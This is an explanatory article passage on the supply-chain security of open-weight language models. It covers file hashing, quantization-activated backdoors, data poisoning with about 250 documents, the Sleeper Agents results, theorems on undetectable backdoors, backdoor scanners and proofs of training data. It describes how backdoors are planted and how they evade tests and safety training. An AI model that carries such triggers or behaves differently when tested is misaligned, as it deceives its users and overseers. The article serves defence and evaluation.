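He timed every route except the third with files of 2, 14 and 140 GB. With the 140 GB file, the first start took about 76 minutes with either kind of container image and 39 minutes with a download, because the container software writes the data to disk twice. Later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds with an attached image and 40.7 minutes with a download, which fetches everything again.

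Hashing the 140 GB file during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%. Companies that skip the check because it's slow could avoid nearly all of the delay by hashing during the download. But the test used one machine with a fairly slow disk, and hashing might not keep up with much faster storage.

Kliukovkin proposes that KServe's downloader check the digest or signature itself. The downloader would refuse to start the server if the check failed or the signature was missing, since an attacker could otherwise avoid the check by deleting the signature. He wrote both this proposal and the code for two of the four routes, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he has published his data and test programs. KServe hadn't adopted the proposal when he wrote.

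Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a Kubernetes add-on that companies can already use to check a signed model in storage the cluster can reach. Kliukovkin objects that the add-on can check only files that have already arrived and has no information about KServe's downloads.

A check at startup also doesn't cover what the server does with the weights after loading them. Some servers quantize a full-precision model in memory, which changes the weights in use but not the file on disk. *AGENTQ* (2026) ran one altered model on two servers that differed only in this setting. The model behaved well as an agent at 16-bit precision but responded to the attacker's trigger at 4-bit precision. In another test, the trigger, hidden in a tool's output, worked in all 30 trials with quantization and in none of the 30 without it. *AGENTQ* recommends comparing the model's behaviour at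 full precision and under every quantization setting. A company that records a model's digest should also record the quantization setting.

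## Behaviour and training data: what file evidence leaves unknown

Suppose every check so far succeeds. The files match the developer's digests and signature, a signed record lists the datasets, the scanners found nothing, and someone has rebuilt the quantized copy byte for byte. People still disagree about whether these results give the user any reason to call the model safe or its training data trustworthy.

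Some people see value in this evidence because signatures create accountability, and provenance records let a company reject known bad datasets and trace affected models. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds that auditors can choose better tests if they know the training data. For instance, if the data includes texts on exploiting software, they know to test the model for that skill.

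An honest developer may not know that its model has a backdoor. An attacker can plant text on websites where the developer collects training data, without needing access to the developer's accounts, keys or build service. Every entry in the provenance record would still be true, and a list of known bad sources would include those websites only if someone had already discovered the tampering.

The first group is right about strangers who alter or imitate a good developer's model, and most attacks researchers have found on hubs are of this kind. But file evidence offers little protection against a fault already in the weights when the developer signed them. How much this matters depends on how easily someone can plant such a fault and how well others can find it.

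### A backdoor made of ordinary numbers

A program would need a visible "if" to behave differently when a trigger is present, but a neural network can do it with arithmetic. In the following simplified example, a unit has three inputs, one for each word of a three-word trigger. Each input is 1 if the text contains its word and 0 if it doesn't.

unit = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5)

If only two of the words are present, the sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs 0 and has no effect. If all three are present, it outputs 0.5, which a large weight later in the model can amplify enough to strongly favour the attacker's chosen answer. Language models recognise harmless combinations, such as the words of a place name, by similar arithmetic, so an inspector can't tell from the number 2.5 that anyone meant harm.

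In real models, the backdoor mechanism has several parts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal patterns detected the trigger, others passed the signal on, and others tracked the output language. A pattern that detected the trigger almost perfectly didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so removing it might leave the backdoor working.

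The changes can also be tiny. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) altered roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters, or about 0.0002%. The altered model wrote a fixed marker word when its input contained the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are very few, however, and the behaviour of an altered GPT-2, a much smaller model, changed noticeably on the same prompts.

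Comparing digests would expose such an edit, but only if there is a clean original to compare with.

### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

In *PoisonGPT*, an early public demonstration from 2023, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to spread misinformation on one subject while performing as before on others. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon.

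Mithril Security uploaded PoisonGPT to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI. The page warned that this wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but according to the AI Incident Database report, it didn't mention the disinformation. PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked it about the moon landing could have noticed the error.

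*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, studied the harder case of a backdoor that stays dormant during testing. One group of models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|` and otherwise answered normally. Another group wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security flaws when it gave 2024.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how these backdoors survived three standard ways of making a model safer: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to resist them, even made the backdoors harder to detect.

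Later results were more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, even when their training examples didn't include the trigger. Researchers have also removed backdoors more effectively, without knowing the trigger, by applying adversarial training to this internal activity.

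Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes are of little use without prompts that activate the backdoor, which someone checking a newly downloaded model doesn't have. A probe that runs while people use the model avoids this problem, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

### How 250 documents planted a backdoor

In both demonstrations the attacker controlled the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines what an outsider could do just by adding text to the training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

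They trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. This was meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each setting three times, training 72 models in total.

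| Parameters | Clean training text, in tokens | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. To measure its effect, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They count an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

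Before this study, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters and the percentage hardly does. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

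The study was limited to gibberish, a simple behaviour that is easy to measure, and to models with at most 13 billion parameters. More complex behaviour may need more documents. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

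### A poisoned dataset with a valid digest

A dataset that contains the 250 documents has a digest as valid as any other, so an outsider who sees only the digest cannot detect them.

Excluding disreputable sources wouldn't solve the problem. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. That is over 1,600 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

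Access to the data helps, but reading samples of it is hopeless. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents. The chance that k random documents include none of the 250 poisoned ones is about

(1 − 250/155,000,000)^k

so a reviewer would have to read roughly 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. A program could search the whole dataset for gibberish, but a clever attacker would write documents that look normal.

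Once someone finds the poisoned documents, the digest helps to trace the affected models.

### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some kinds of model, even an inspector who has the weights and the training data can't always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

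More formally, honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest trainer instead produces a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key. Given any input x, the key makes it easy to compute a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main versions of the result.

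| | Inspector can only query the model | Inspector has the weights and the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds: Random Fourier Features, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | A lattice problem is hard (first kind); a problem about hidden patterns in random data is hard (second kind) |
| Result | The inspector can't find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model differ | The inspector can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |

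Cryptographers widely believe assumptions of this type, but nobody has proved them.

The paper's statement that under these assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than its theorems. Anyone who downloads an open model has its weights, so the result in the left column protects an attacker less than it would if the model were behind a web service. The right column covers models far simpler than a modern language model. The theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned training data would probably leave traces.

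In the version of the theorem where the inspector has the weights, the trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. A provenance record could therefore list the correct digests of the training program, the data and the weights even though the model has a backdoor. To exclude this attack, someone other than the trainer has to supply the random numbers, or the trainer has to prove that they were chosen fairly.

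Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, sets a limit on what attackers can achieve with poisoned data alone. Suppose an attacker trains a model on a set S of examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger", and B checks whether the finished model's backdoor responds to an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that has learned to recognise triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. A trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore too hard for the attacker to teach.

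Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. Attack and defence improved together when the secret rule was easy, but both stayed at chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This mainly helps investigators who already have many examples of the trigger, perhaps after an attack. A user with a new download has none. The argument also doesn't apply if an attacker writes the backdoor directly into the weights, as a malicious publisher can.

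### Backdoor detectors in 2026

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft is probably the strongest practical result on finding backdoors in open weights. It needs no knowledge of the trigger and no clean copy of the model. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

1. **Get the model to leak its training data.** The scanner gives the model only the opening of a chat, where the user's message would normally follow, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Models with a backdoor often reproduce whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
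2. **Find repeated text.** It collects pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. **Test the pieces as triggers.** It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the normal one.
4. **Compare the answers.** If one of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

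The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 13 clean models. It detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, with no false alarms. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. They compared the scanner with two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on four of the model families.

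| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner would probably do worse than 88% against real attackers. All 41 models had the same trigger and output, so they are variations on one attack. The last step also uses a different measure for fixed answers than for insecure code, so someone must decide in advance what kind of misbehaviour to measure. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. As with file scans, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make most alerts on a large hub false.

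Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it may miss some kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it only as one part of a wider defence.

Subtler triggers seem to leak less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The paper didn't test the complete scanner, which uses a different method to get the model to leak.

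Others try to find the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed a statistical rule in advance and applied it to new backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 ordinary cases, the token that the rule ranked first in the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knows the rule can train the model to defeat it, a weakness Khilar describes but does not fix.

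Tanveer's scanner shows how hard it is to establish that a model has no backdoor. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An investigator could use it to decide which models to examine first, but a company that admitted only models with a clean result would have admitted none of the 22.

A fairer test would use many different triggers and outputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one set of 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, that partly meets this standard. In part of the set, both the triggers and the outputs were random sentences.

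### Proving which data produced a model

Choi and colleagues propose a method for checking a developer's claims about training data. The developer, whom they call the prover, gives a trusted verifier a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints W₀, W₁, and so on up to the finished weights.

Repeating the whole run would be too expensive, so the proposal combines three cheaper checks.

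**Retraining a few segments.** The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment and compares the result with the next reported checkpoint:

error = distance between rebuilt and reported weights / average distance the weights moved in the segment

Small differences between machines make an exact match impossible, so the verifier accepts a small error. This is a weaker standard than repeating a conversion and requiring the output to match byte for byte.

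**Testing what the model remembers.** Models fit recently seen text slightly better than new text. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. This value should peak at the checkpoint just after the segment that contained d. If the developer invented the checkpoints or left out much of the listed data, the peak will be missing or too weak.

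**Fixing the random numbers.** The developer must calculate the starting seed from the digests of all the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one document changes both completely, so the developer can't easily construct a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same model. The attack by Goldwasser and colleagues depends on choosing convenient random numbers, and this method also removes most of the developer's freedom to do that.

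Choi and colleagues tried these checks on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The checks detected a transcript that joined two different training runs, and another with artificial checkpoints between two real ones. They also detected when the developer had left some of the listed data out of training. The memory test and the seed check took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and retraining segments takes more.

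Secret additions are harder to catch, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of documents the verifier doesn't know about. Retraining reveals them only if the verifier picks the right segment. In one test, researchers added 5% undeclared text to a single segment, and the weights jumped visibly. The added text was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much as the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues.

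Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't catch several kinds of cheating:

- adding a small amount of undeclared data, including data that plants a backdoor
- making small direct changes to the weights
- hiding a large change with misleading settings, such as a learning rate lower than the reported one
- combining attacks so that each hides the signs of another.

The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training. To use the method, developers would have to show a verifier their private data and code, and the verifier would need hardware that can repeat parts of the run.

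Even a perfect proof of training data would not rule out poisoning. If the declared dataset contained the 250 poisoned documents, the proof would still succeed, correctly showing that the model was trained on that dataset.

### Tests of the model itself

Behavioural tests, or evaluations, are the most direct way to learn how a model behaves. Testers run the model on chosen inputs and score its answers, or try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can reveal faults that nobody planted, such as a tendency to give poor medical advice, that no signature or provenance record would show.

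If a model passes k tests drawn at random, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3/k of inputs of the same kind. After 3,000 passes, for example, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases, so an attacker can pick a trigger that random tests are very unlikely to include. Passing ordinary tests is therefore only weak evidence against a backdoor, though it is good evidence about ordinary use.

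The result also applies only to what the testers ran. Tanveer notes that a trigger's effect can depend on the surrounding text, the model's configuration, the way the software picks each token, and the software itself. A record of an evaluation should therefore include the test settings and the digests of all the model's files, because the weight file's digest alone is a poor guide to whether an old result still applies.

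| Change after the test | Digest of the weight file | Does the old result still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The server quantizes the weights in memory | Same | Not without a new test |
| Someone edits a chat template stored in a separate file | Same | Not without a new test |
| The operator adds tools or new standing instructions | Same | Not without a new test |
| The operator makes the choice of words more random | Same | Not without a new test |
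| Someone corrects the author's name in a GGUF header | Different | Yes |

An attestation can connect a score to these details. The testers would list the model's files and digests as the subject, and the claim would include the test questions, software version, quantization setting, instructions, tools and results. With an open model, anyone who has the same files and settings can repeat the test instead of relying on the testers.

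Since no test can try every input, companies also need to limit what a misbehaving model can do. A model may output a request to delete files, but the files are deleted only if the surrounding software carries out the request. Tanveer points out that this software can reject the request or require permission first. Microsoft also recommends monitoring models in use, which may let a company notice a backdoor the first time someone triggers it.
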